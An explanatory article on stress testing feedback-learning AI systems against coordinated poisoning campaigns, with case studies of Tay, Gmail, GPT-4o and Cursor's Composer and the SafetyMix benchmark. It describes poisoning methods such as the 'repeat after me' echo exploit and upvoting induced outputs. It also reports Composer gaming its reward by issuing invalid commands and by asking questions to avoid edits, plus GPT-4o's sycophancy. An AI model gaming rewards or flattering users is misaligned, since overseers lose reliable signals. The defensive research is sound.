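# Stress testing systems that learn from users against coordinated hostile feedback

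## How systems learn from users, and what coordination changes

Stress testing against coordinated hostile feedback means simulating, before a system's release, a group of users who act together to steer what it learns. The practice matters because many AI systems keep changing after release. A discussion site reorders posts as votes arrive, a spam filter adjusts when people press "report", and some chatbots and coding assistants now train on their conversations with users. Developers build systems this way because users run into failures that laboratory tests don't cover, but this also lets users teach a system something bad, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

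A feedback channel is any way that users' behaviour changes the system, such as votes, ratings, reports, corrections or conversations. The update rule is the procedure that uses feedback to change a model, ranking or threshold. A coordinated campaign is feedback from several accounts, run by one or more people, meant to produce the same change in the system.

### From one user's reaction to everyone's system

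Suppose a programmer asks Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, to fix a bug, dislikes the result and writes back to complain. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses such feedback to update the model. Software in the editor turns the exchange into a signal. Cursor combines that signal with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from other sessions, converts the data into rewards, and computes how to adjust all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The company then runs the updated model against its test suites and deploys it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, after which other programmers use a model that the complaint has very slightly changed.

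Systems can learn from users who never press a feedback button. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as the feedback, since a follow-up often reveals that the answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. The record of an interaction then consists of the request, the response, and the user's follow-up. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the follow-up may not be a reliable basis for a lasting change. People change the subject, or thank the assistant and give up. Usable reactions therefore have to be separated from the rest before the update.

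This filter shapes what the system learns as much as the feedback does. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Invalid commands therefore never earned a penalty, and Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured how a filter's mistakes affect learning over time. A small language model did simulated shopping tasks by day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One version of the judge, a separate model that read the simulated user's reaction, mistook polite resignation for approval. Three of the five runs with that judge collapsed after the first night of training on such attempts. Across 97 two-week runs with various judges, those with a larger share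 of failed attempts among the accepted ones tended to end with worse results (rank correlation −0.81). None of these simulated users was hostile. Hostile users who know what the filter accepts can coordinate to supply more of the same kind of bad training examples deliberately.

In the last step of the procedure in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developer returns each updated model to users to collect the next round of data. The paper presents this as a virtuous cycle, in which better models produce better data. The same cycle can also make models and data worse, because a campaign that changes the model in one round also changes the conversations used to train the next one.

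### What the update changes

A ranking is the easiest thing for a campaign to change and the easiest to repair. Removing the hostile votes and recounting restores the old order. A filter threshold is a cut-off, such as the number of reports at which a moderation system hides a post. If the developer lets the threshold adjust to past reports, a campaign can shift it and so affect posts that its members never reported.

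A classifier, such as a spam filter, learns which features mark a bad message, so false reports about some messages change how it classifies others. This is an old problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology dates the first poisoning attacks on spam classifiers to 2008 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

Chatbots often learn from users through a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score responses and whose scores then guide the training of the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built at Meta from "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. It was trained on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a Love reaction, then used alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In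 a live trial, Love reactions rose by 9.7% when the Love score had a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at a weight of 0.3. Under strong optimisation, the chatbot also began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The weight therefore affects how much a coordinated campaign would change the chatbot's behaviour. Little of the campaign's feedback would be removed beforehand, because Han and colleagues did no major filtering of this data and kept the adversarial examples, relying on the safety score to counteract them.

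User feedback adjusts Composer's weights more directly, so hostile feedback leaves no entry to delete afterwards. To undo its effect, the developer must go back to an earlier version and train again without it, which requires knowing which feedback was hostile.

### Why coordination is not noise

Every feedback channel receives careless and mistaken input, and developers reasonably expect it to cancel out. If 300 careless people vote at random on an item with 10,000 evenly split votes, their upvotes and downvotes nearly cancel. They leave a surplus of about 17 votes (the square root of 300) on one side, and the share of upvotes stays within roughly a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. If 300 people instead agree to vote up, the share rises to 5,300 out of 10,300, or 51.5%. That shift is about three times the chance variation, since 10,000 independent coin tosses would typically stray from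 an even split by 0.5 percentage points.

The more votes an item has, the smaller the proportion of hostile votes needed to shift its share by more than chance would. Adding *m* coordinated votes to *n* evenly split ones moves the share by about *m*/2*n*, while chance variation is 1/(2√*n*), so the ratio is about *m*/√*n*. For an item with a million votes, 3,000 hostile ones (0.3%) give the same ratio of three that required 3% for the smaller item in the example. The shift is also smaller, at 0.15 percentage points, and whether it matters depends on how finely the system distinguishes between items. It is enough to change the order on a page where neighbouring items differ by a tenth of a point.

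Collecting more votes does not fix the problem. If hostile voters remain 3% of the total, the shift stays at 1.5 points while the random error shrinks, so the system becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. Nobody can detect the campaign from the total either, because the item's true share is unknown and a slightly better than average item would also receive 51.5%.

The damage in this arithmetic comes from errors that point the same way, and people can produce those without any agreement. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated the fact-checking scheme on the platform X, in which volunteers rate explanatory notes and an algorithm publishes those it infers to be helpful across political leanings. A filter drops raters unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's verdicts. In the simulation, bad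 raters, each acting alone, marked down any note good enough to publish. While they were few, the filter removed most of them. When they made up about 12% of all raters, it failed completely and no helpful note was published. By then the bad raters had shifted the consensus the filter judged them against, which can happen when a filter learns from the same ratings as the ranking.

Coordinated raters, who marked down only notes with one political leaning, needed a larger share, about 20%. At that share, they suppressed every helpful note on that side and left the suppression rate on the other side unchanged. These percentages come from synthetic raters who follow the algorithm's own assumptions about people, so they are a poor guide to how many accounts a real campaign would need. How the pattern of suppression differed between the two failures is more useful than the percentages.

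A defence against coordination has to compare ratings with each other, because each hostile vote is unremarkable alone. X has announced such a check. According to Social Media Today, when X's scoring detects anomalous correlations between contributors, it treats their ratings as if they came from one user. In the example above, 300 votes would count as one. But honest people with similar views also produce correlated ratings. X also promises only to stop such ratings from helping a note reach "helpful" status, whereas the raters in the simulation were pushing notes down.

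### What the tester must write down

A claim that a system is "robust to manipulation" is meaningful only if it specifies the manipulation. A threat model does this by describing what the attacker wants, controls and knows, and what resources the attacker has.

The attacker's goal comes first because it determines what to measure. NIST separates attacks on availability, which make the system worse for everybody, from attacks on integrity, which make it produce the output the attacker wants. Integrity attacks include targeted poisoning, which changes the system's behaviour on a few chosen cases, and backdoor poisoning, which plants a hidden trigger so that the system behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern. In NIST's scheme, only backdoor attacks require control of both training data and later inputs, because someone must plant the pattern and someone must later use it.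 A test that measures only average quality can catch general damage but will miss targeted and backdoor poisoning.

The tester should also record how many accounts are involved, their share of all active users, and whether they belong to many people or to one. Three hundred accounts run by one person are probably cheaper to assemble and easier to detect than three hundred recruits.

Users' control over inputs and labels varies by channel. A voter on a discussion site labels a post, up or down, that somebody else wrote. A chatbot user chooses the prompt and the vote but cannot write the response. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how an attacker can get around this limit by writing a prompt that makes the model produce the wanted text some of the time, then upvoting that text when it appears. Where a system learns from follow-up messages, the attacker writes the feedback itself in free text,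 which can express much more than a vote.

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker can only use it as any customer does, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and recommends white-box analysis for finding the worst case. Attackers of some real systems can have nearly white-box knowledge. For example, X publishes the code and rating data of Community Notes, so a would-be manipulator can simulate a campaign on their own computer, much as Truong and colleagues did.

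An adaptive attacker watches how the system changes and chooses the next feedback accordingly. If a new version is released every five hours, the attacker can observe several a day. The attacker's budget covers money, time and the number of interactions the accounts can make before someone closes them. The test is informative only if this budget is limited, because an attacker with no limit could supply all the feedback and control whatever the system learns from it.

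### Three measures

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplies. A tester should report both the rate and the number of poisoned examples, because the rate depends heavily on the denominator, and the largest denominator gives the figure that would look most reassuring in a safety report. For example, only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the proportion of hearts in their reward model's million training examples to 10%, or 100,000. If a campaign had placed 1,000 of those hearts, its share could correctly be given as 1% of the hearts or 0.1% of the training set. If none of the 100,000 hearts was a duplicate, they came from about 100 million messages, and the campaign's share could also be given as 0.001% of those messages.

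The poisoning rate also depends on the period over which it is measured. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), Pang, Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier for forty passes through clean data, then poisoned every example it received for two more passes. The rate was 100% during the attack and 4.76% over the whole of training.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the updated system does what the attacker wanted. It needs to be compared with how often the same outcome occurs without an attack. In the Community Notes simulation, a sufficiently large campaign suppressed 100% of the helpful notes it targeted, but the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40% of helpful notes even with no bad raters, so only the difference is due to the campaign.

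Collateral damage is the loss of quality for honest users that a campaign causes, intended or not. A campaign for general damage causes only this kind of harm, while a careful targeted campaign keeps it low to avoid attention. Some metrics can miss it. Truong and colleagues found no change in how many helpful non-targeted notes went unpublished, but with 25% coordinated raters, the average helpfulness of the published ones fell several percentage points further below its ideal value.

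### Why testing the finished model is not enough

The usual safety test records a model's outputs on difficult inputs. For a system that learns from users, the test should instead examine the rule that updates the model. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write this rule as a function, θ₍ₜ₊₁₎ = F(θₜ, zₜ), which computes the next parameters from the current parameters θ and a new piece of data z. In their simplest example, the system estimates an average, and without any added defence each new data point moves the estimate by η(z − θ), where η is the learning rate. Two systems with the same θ but learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 give identical answers to every question a tester can ask today, yet the same hostile data point moves the second ten times as far. No test of θ can reveal this difference, because it lies in F.

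Pang and colleagues built an attack that exploits this gap. Over 1,000 updates, they altered the training images so that the classifier kept its accuracy but became very sensitive to one later batch. A single update on that batch, which was itself clean, cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. An inspector who tested the model just before that update would have passed it. The attack required detailed knowledge of the model and control of all the incoming data during the preparation, which is far more than a voter has, so it shows that such an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how likely one is.

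Developers should test each new version before releasing it, as Cursor does, but these tests detect only the problems they measure. When OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for an update of GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became markedly sycophantic, even without a coordinated campaign. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that users in a small live trial had seemed to like the model. Such trials use thumbs ratings as one of their metrics, so a campaign large enough to reach both the training data and the trial could corrupt the measurement along with the model.

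The test should cover the model together with its update rule, including the filter, the weight given to each signal and the release schedule. Testers start with two copies of the same version, update one on ordinary feedback and the other on the same feedback plus the campaign, and compare the results. The test must also run for enough rounds to reveal delayed failures. Kongsilp's best judge, which first checked whether a user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs near the level reached by training on the true outcomes for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of a model that judges its own work.

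## What happened to deployed systems

Microsoft, OpenAI and Cursor have each described how they tested a system that learned from the public, and Google's former head of anti-abuse research has recommended tests for such systems. None of the four reports simulating a hostile campaign and comparing the attacked system with an untouched copy, and the tests they do describe missed different problems.

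### Tay: taught, or told what to say?

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. On the launch page, quoted in Snopes (2016), Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft took it offline about sixteen hours after the release. By then Tay had posted about 96,000 tweets, some praising Hitler or wishing that feminists would burn in hell.

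In an apology reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft wrote that it had planned a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions to make conversations with the bot a positive experience. It blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people and admitted that it had made a "critical oversight" for that specific attack. It did not name the feature the attackers had used.

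An outside writer with experience in software development soon reconstructed the attack from the message board 4chan, on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00 on launch day, and for nearly six hours 4chan's readers abused the bot more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would repeat whatever it received after the words "repeat after me". Within five minutes, someone had posted instructions on 4chan, with proof that they worked.

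Nobody disputes that Tay had a command that made it repeat users' text, but people disagree about what happened to that text afterwards. If Tay only echoed it, the trolls had found a way to publish under Microsoft's name, and the update rule played no part in the scandal. If the text also entered the data Tay used to compose later replies, the campaign was data poisoning.

IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) takes the second view. Its evidence is one exchange, in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". PromptRiskDB, which carries a copy of a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, also reports that Tay repeated the trolls' language to innocent users. Rivas, Chelsi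 and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, also write that Tay learned the phrases it parroted, but they cite no code or logs and rely on press articles. They repeat some of the drama of those articles, writing that Tay went from finding humans "super cool" to hating everybody in minutes, although the timestamps in their own table put the two tweets more than twelve hours apart.

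The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space originally claimed that phrases Tay repeated entered its language system and resurfaced in later conversations. The blogger then looked for an example, found none and withdrew the claim. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* quotes reporters at The Verge, who searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, though some of the weirder ones were unprompted.

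The Gervais reply is weak evidence for either side. Microsoft had built Tay from public data and material by comedians before trolls reached it, and a program that strings together associations from a large body of text could connect atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler without users' help. Only Microsoft could check, by putting the same question to a copy of Tay that had not been exposed to 4chan users. The company declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written Tay's algorithm.

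If abuse alone had taught Tay quickly, nearly six hours of it should have changed Tay's replies before anyone found the command, but the blogger saw no change. This is only weak evidence against learning, because the blogger was reading what trolls chose to share, and a system may collect conversations for hours before it trains on them. The promise of a smarter Tay is also ambiguous, because the launch page tied it to a more personalised experience, which could mean that Tay remembered each user separately. In that case the trolls would mostly have spoiled their own conversations.

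Tay certainly repeated what users said, but whether it learned from them is an open question, and nobody outside Microsoft has had the logs. This makes Tay a shakier example of a poisoned chatbot than its reputation suggests. The same blog post describes a tiny but better-documented case. A developer found that a home-made chatbot had started making racist remarks a day or two after its launch, and traced them through the logs to one vitriolic user. Months later the remarks had become rarer but had not stopped.

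Which test Microsoft missed depends on which account is right. If the echo command was to blame, a tester would have found the problem by typing "repeat after me" and then a slur, without studying how the system learned. The blogger suspects that developers had added the command for their own use and forgotten to remove it. There had also been a warning the year before, when, according to Fortune (2016), Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages of *Mein Kampf*.

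If Tay did learn, testers needed to let a hostile group talk to it for a day, then question it from fresh accounts and compare its answers with those of a copy the group had not talked to. Word filters could not have replaced this test, because a person can deny the Holocaust without using a vulgar word. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Tay had some filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against trolls.

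*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) recommends that people closely monitor the output of software that keeps learning after release, for at least the first 24 hours, so that the public never sees the offensive part. This would have been practical even for Tay, which posted 96,000 tweets in sixteen hours, or 100 a minute. At five seconds per tweet, eight or nine people working at once could have read them all. Miller and colleagues add that if the offensive tweets had been withheld, the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. That would have made it much harder for them to refine their methods.

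Testers also need to keep the test copy away from the public. According to Rivas and colleagues, Microsoft's team accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it, and the bot repeatedly posted the same complaint about being rushed, reaching more than 200,000 feeds.

### Spammers who vote for spam

Unlike Tay's attackers, who wanted a laugh, spammers have a financial reason to keep attacking. Gmail learns in part from its users' corrections, including reports that a message in the spam folder is not spam. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report massive amounts of spam as legitimate to try to shift the classifier's boundary between good mail and bad. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

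He gives no number of accounts or reports, and he does not say whether any attempt changed the filter. The four attempts are only those that Google noticed. An effect has been measured in the laboratory, where Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a filter that learns from word statistics, useless. That figure can't be assumed to apply to Gmail, which combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker who shifts one component may still not get any spam through.

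Bursztein recommends three safeguards, and developers can test each with simulated attacks before release. One is to limit how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for instance by capping the number of examples per user. A cap makes a campaign more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If each account can contribute ten reports, an attacker who wants to supply 1% of a million training messages needs 1,000 accounts, and Bursztein describes busy black markets for accounts, which he blames largely on the spread of rate limits. Testers should therefore base the size of the simulated campaign on what accounts cost.

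He would also compare each new classifier with the previous one, for example by running it silently on the same live traffic and counting how often the two disagree. This should catch a sudden change. A patient attacker can spread the change over many updates so that each difference is small, so the comparison also needs to include a much older version.

His remaining safeguard is a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must sort correctly before launch. As long as the developer keeps users' reports out of this collection, no campaign can corrupt it. But it covers only the kinds of spam somebody thought to include, so it won't detect a spammer who is teaching the filter to accept a new style of message.

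Attackers can also use feedback to harm innocent people. Bursztein gives the example of a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the CNN app's rating in the Apple and Google app stores. He advises developers never to let such feedback trigger a penalty until they have checked that it is authentic. But Google has also seen attackers give fake positive feedback to legitimate content, sometimes to hide their own activity and sometimes to get the content's owner punished for cheating. Attackers can exploit a rule that penalises whoever benefits from fake votes, so a stress test should include a group that gives its target fake positive feedback.

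Defenders can sometimes detect a campaign from the submissions themselves. PromptRiskDB has a case from 2020 in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had sent many samples to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples' code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all of them had the same compile time, because the sender had used a tool to generate variants of a single file. Some variants did not run but still counted as members of the family. A filter for matching compile times would have removed this batch, but an attacker who knew about the filter could have varied the times.

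### GPT-4o: ratings that went wrong without an attacker

OpenAI's two accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 describe in some detail how a release process can fail to catch a problem caused by a feedback signal, although hostile users did not cause this one.

Like Meta's chatbot, GPT-4o learns from several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's analysis, the changes in this update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

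An example with invented numbers shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. At 25% the two answers tie, and at 30% the flattering one wins by 0.9 to 0.7. A campaign could also make the flattering answer win without any change in the weights. At 20%, its members would only have to widen the gap in the thumbs signal from three points to slightly more than four. Real training is messier, but a developer can estimate the same kind of margin before release and test whether a campaign of plausible size could overcome it.

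It is unclear how much the ratings were to blame. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the rollout, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI said it thinks that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data may each have contributed once they were combined, though each had looked beneficial alone. Comparing the full update with the same update without the thumbs signal would settle the question, but neither post includes that comparison.

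The model passed its release tests because none of them tracked sycophancy. The offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model, which is different from the danger of users changing the model for everyone else. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in its live trial had liked it.

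The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the failure reached many people even though it lasted less than a week.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the trial results look good. Both measures would help against hostile ratings, though the sycophancy tests would help only against a campaign that pushed the model towards flattery. The company also proposed an extra "alpha" phase in which users who opt in try a model before launch. An organised group could exploit this phase, because people who want to steer the model have more reason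 than most to sign up.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, while Cursor can release five versions of Composer in little more than a day. At Cursor's pace, nobody can run several days of expert testing before each release, so automatic checks and monitoring after release have to catch most problems.

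Besides learning to issue invalid commands on purpose, Composer learned to exploit a second loophole in its reward. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalized for code it didn't write, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. This is harder to spot than a broken command because asking is often the right thing to do, and the problem was visible only in the total number of questions. However often Composer asked, the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the rate of edits would have dropped steeply without a correction. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

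Jackson and colleagues conclude from such episodes that every exploit amounts to a bug report. They reason that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users who are trying to get work done will object. This is a good argument as long as the users want the model to work. A group that wants Composer to get worse, or to favour a particular software package, can attack it through those same objections. Jackson and colleagues describe no test against such users.

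Cursor checks releases with evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench. These should reveal a version that has become clearly worse at coding, but a preference for one software package over an equally good one might not lower the score. Cursor also ran a live trial when it improved Composer 1.5 in this way. Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Hostile accounts could influence the first two figures, since it is easy to keep an edit in a throwaway project or send a polite reply.

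These gains are small, and when two or three per cent counts as progress, a hostile campaign that makes a system 0.1% worse will be very hard to detect. On the fastest schedule, 33 versions fit into a week. If each were 0.1% worse than the one before, none would look like a significant regression, but the system would be about 3% worse after a week. Comparing every new version with one from a week or a month earlier would reveal this drift with little effort.

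Cursor's size gives it some protection. The training signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch of data, so a handful of accounts would probably achieve little. That protection would shrink if Cursor built the versions of Composer it is exploring for particular organisations or types of work, because each would learn from fewer people. A hundred hostile accounts make up 0.1% of 100,000 users but 10% of 1,000. Cursor also expects tasks to get longer and users to give less frequent but clearer feedback, so each reaction, including a hostile one, may carry more weight in the update.

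### What the public record leaves out

All of this evidence comes from companies that chose what to publish, or from outsiders working with what they could see. For example, OpenAI disclosed only in its second post, a few days after the first, that expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was off. Without that disclosure, the failure would look like a gap in the tests, when it was partly due to a decision to discount a warning. Bursztein keeps some of Gmail's defences secret so that spammers can't read about them. The loopholes that Cursor describes are ones it has closed, and a company that knew of an open one would have good reason not to publicise it.

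Almost none of the reports on these attacks give their size. Microsoft mentions only a "subset of people". The CNN app received thousands of one-star ratings, but the total number of ratings isn't given, so their share is unknown. Developers therefore can't use these cases to calculate a poisoning rate or to decide whether to simulate fifty hostile accounts or fifty thousand.

The records also lack a proper comparison group. OpenAI could compare GPT-4o before and after the update, but the two versions differed in several ways besides the ratings. Cursor's live trial measured whether an update helped, but the update had learned from whatever users sent, hostile or not. After a real attack, a company can train a second copy without the hostile feedback, but it can leave out only the feedback it has identified, so it will miss the attackers who hid best. A campaign that nobody noticed leaves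 no incident report, so the small number of known cases is not evidence that such campaigns rarely work.

To find out how much damage a given number of hostile users can do, a developer has to create the users and decide beforehand which are hostile.

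## Tests with simulated users

In a test with simulated users, the tester knows which reports are false and can count how many false and honest reports a filter removes. The tester can also try a perfect filter, which removes all the hostile data and nothing else. No company has such a filter, but comparing real filters with it shows how much they could improve.

### SafetyMix and its trolls

Meta's researchers built a benchmark called SafetyMix in 2022, when the company wanted a chatbot to learn from the public. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the benchmark, in which a classifier learns from simulated users which messages are safe and which are unsafe. It uses 30,000 real messages that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project, half in ordinary language and half as deliberately difficult cases, such as abuse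 without swear words. Ju and colleagues assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and decided how each type of user would label them.

A matrix describes each type by giving the probability of every reported label for every true one. For a troll who flips 80% of labels, it looks like this:

| | Message is safe | Message is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Troll reports "safe" | 20% | 80% |
| Troll reports "unsafe" | 80% | 20% |

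Honest users, or "helpers", always report the true label, so their matrix has 100% in the top left and bottom right cells. A "safe troll" marks everything as safe, which puts 100% in both cells of the top row, and an "unsafe troll" marks everything as unsafe, which puts 100% in both cells of the bottom row. A "lazy troll" replaces 80% of labels with random ones. Half of the random labels are right by chance, so 40% of a lazy troll's labels are wrong.

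The remaining two types send only difficult messages. "Master trolls" flip 80% of labels, as ordinary trolls do. "Gaslight trolls" send only unsafe messages and mark every one as safe.

Each experiment used 200 training messages from about 20 users, half of them helpers and half trolls of a single type. With ordinary trolls, 80 of the 200 labels are wrong. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier on this mixture and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Since 900 of those are safe, they averaged the classifier's accuracy on safe messages with its accuracy on unsafe ones. A classifier that labelled every message safe would therefore have an error rate of 50%, even though it would be right about 900 messages.

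The error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when they included ordinary trolls. In a separate test, the error rate rose steadily with the proportion of wrong labels, reaching about 50% when half of the labels were wrong.

These trolls make up a far larger share of users than most real attackers could. A benchmark this small can't represent a campaign that supplies 1% of the data, because 1% would be only two messages. SafetyMix is more useful for comparing defences under heavy attack than for estimating how many hostile users a system can tolerate.

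### Judging messages or judging people

All the SafetyMix filters that delete data use the same method to look for wrong labels. Ju and colleagues split the training messages into groups and predicted the labels in each group with a model trained only on the other groups. A user's label is suspect if it differs from the prediction.

Per-example removal deletes every suspect message. Per-user removal calculates the share of each user's labels that is suspect and deletes everything from users above a chosen threshold. The combined method first deletes all data from users above the threshold, then deletes suspect messages from the remaining users. Ju and colleagues next train a model on the remaining data and use it to clean the validation set, the 24 messages that help decide when to stop training. Finally, they train the classifier on the cleaned data.

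An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to filter by user rather than by message. Suppose the models' predictions differ from 20% of honest users' labels and 70% of trolls' labels, and that these mismatches are independent of each other. Deleting every message with a mismatch would remove a fifth of the honest data. If each user has ten messages and the filter deletes only users with more than five mismatches, it removes 85% of the trolls and 0.6% of the helpers.

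An attacker can weaken this defence by spreading the same labels over more accounts. With two messages per account, the filter would act only if the models disputed both, and it would catch 49% of the hostile accounts. SafetyMix doesn't test this, because its trolls write about as many messages as its helpers.

The error rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Mixed with helpers | No defence | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined | Perfect filter |
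|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ordinary trolls | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 8 |
| Master trolls | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 5 |
| Lazy trolls | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Safe trolls | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Unsafe trolls | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Gaslight trolls | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 5 |

The combined method cut the error rate from 31% to 12% against ordinary trolls, and raised it by one percentage point when nobody attacked. These figures are averages over ten runs with about 20 users each, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the 19-point improvement against ordinary trolls is much larger.

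The filter achieved this although it was not very accurate. It removed 83% of the mislabelled messages, but only 54% of the messages it removed were mislabelled. At these rates, with 80 of 200 messages mislabelled, it deleted about 66 of the mislabelled messages and 57 of the 120 correctly labelled ones. About 14 of the remaining 77 messages were mislabelled, so the share of wrong labels fell from 40% to 18%. A company with plenty of data can tolerate losing many good examples, but one that learns from rare feedback, such as reports of an unusual kind of abuse, may not be able to.

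### The troll that turned the filter around

Every filter that deleted data raised the error rate against gaslight trolls. The rate was 21% without a defence, 28% with the combined method and 38% with per-user removal.

The filter probably fails because its models learn from the same poisoned data. Nobody in this mixture submits a difficult unsafe message with the correct label, so the models have no examples showing that such messages are unsafe. The trolls also submit most of the unsafe messages and label them all as safe. Even if half of the helpers' messages were unsafe, the trolls' unsafe messages would outnumber them two to one. The models' predictions therefore tend to match the trolls' labels and contradict honest users' warnings. Per-example filtering found only 12% of the mislabelled messages, and 71% of the messages it flagged as mislabelled had correct labels. The Community Notes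 filter failed in a similar way in the simulation by Truong and colleagues.

Per-user removal led to the worst classifier of all, even though every message it deleted came from a gaslight troll and it found 63% of the trolls' messages. Deleting all of the trolls' messages lowered the error rate to 5%, so deleting most of them should have helped. Ju and colleagues do not explain the result, but the validation set may have contributed, since it is tiny and also contains trolls' labels. A filter that finds many hostile messages may still fail to improve the system, so testers should judge it only after the system has retrained on the remaining messages.

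Gaslight trolls are also among the more realistic types. The spammers who report spam to Gmail as legitimate mail do much the same thing.

### From SafetyMix to BlenderBot 3

Meta wanted these filters for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to retrain the chatbot on users' conversations in large batches, so that it would not change while people were talking to it. The paper cites Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do.

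Ju and colleagues tested their methods on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. A majority vote of three crowdworkers decided whether each message was a good response. Ju and colleagues then compared two ways of finding the bad responses. The per-example method used the message's score from an existing safety classifier. The user-level method, Soft PURR, combined that score with the average score of the same user's other messages, and it did better.

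This supports the idea that bad behaviour clusters by person, which is the basis of user-level filtering, but it is weak evidence that the filters stop hostile feedback. The messages had no labels from users, so the test measured how well each method detected poor or offensive messages. The combined method, which did best in most of the SafetyMix comparisons, was not tested.

Meta later trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations and ratings. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classed about 30% of participants as adversarial. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary.

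People who abused the chatbot did not necessarily give it false feedback. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers approved of 92% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 85% of the replies that users had not rated. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 81% and 77%. A like from an abusive user was therefore weaker evidence that a reply was good, but Meta could still learn from it. A tester who gives every rude user a troll's matrix would exaggerate the attack.

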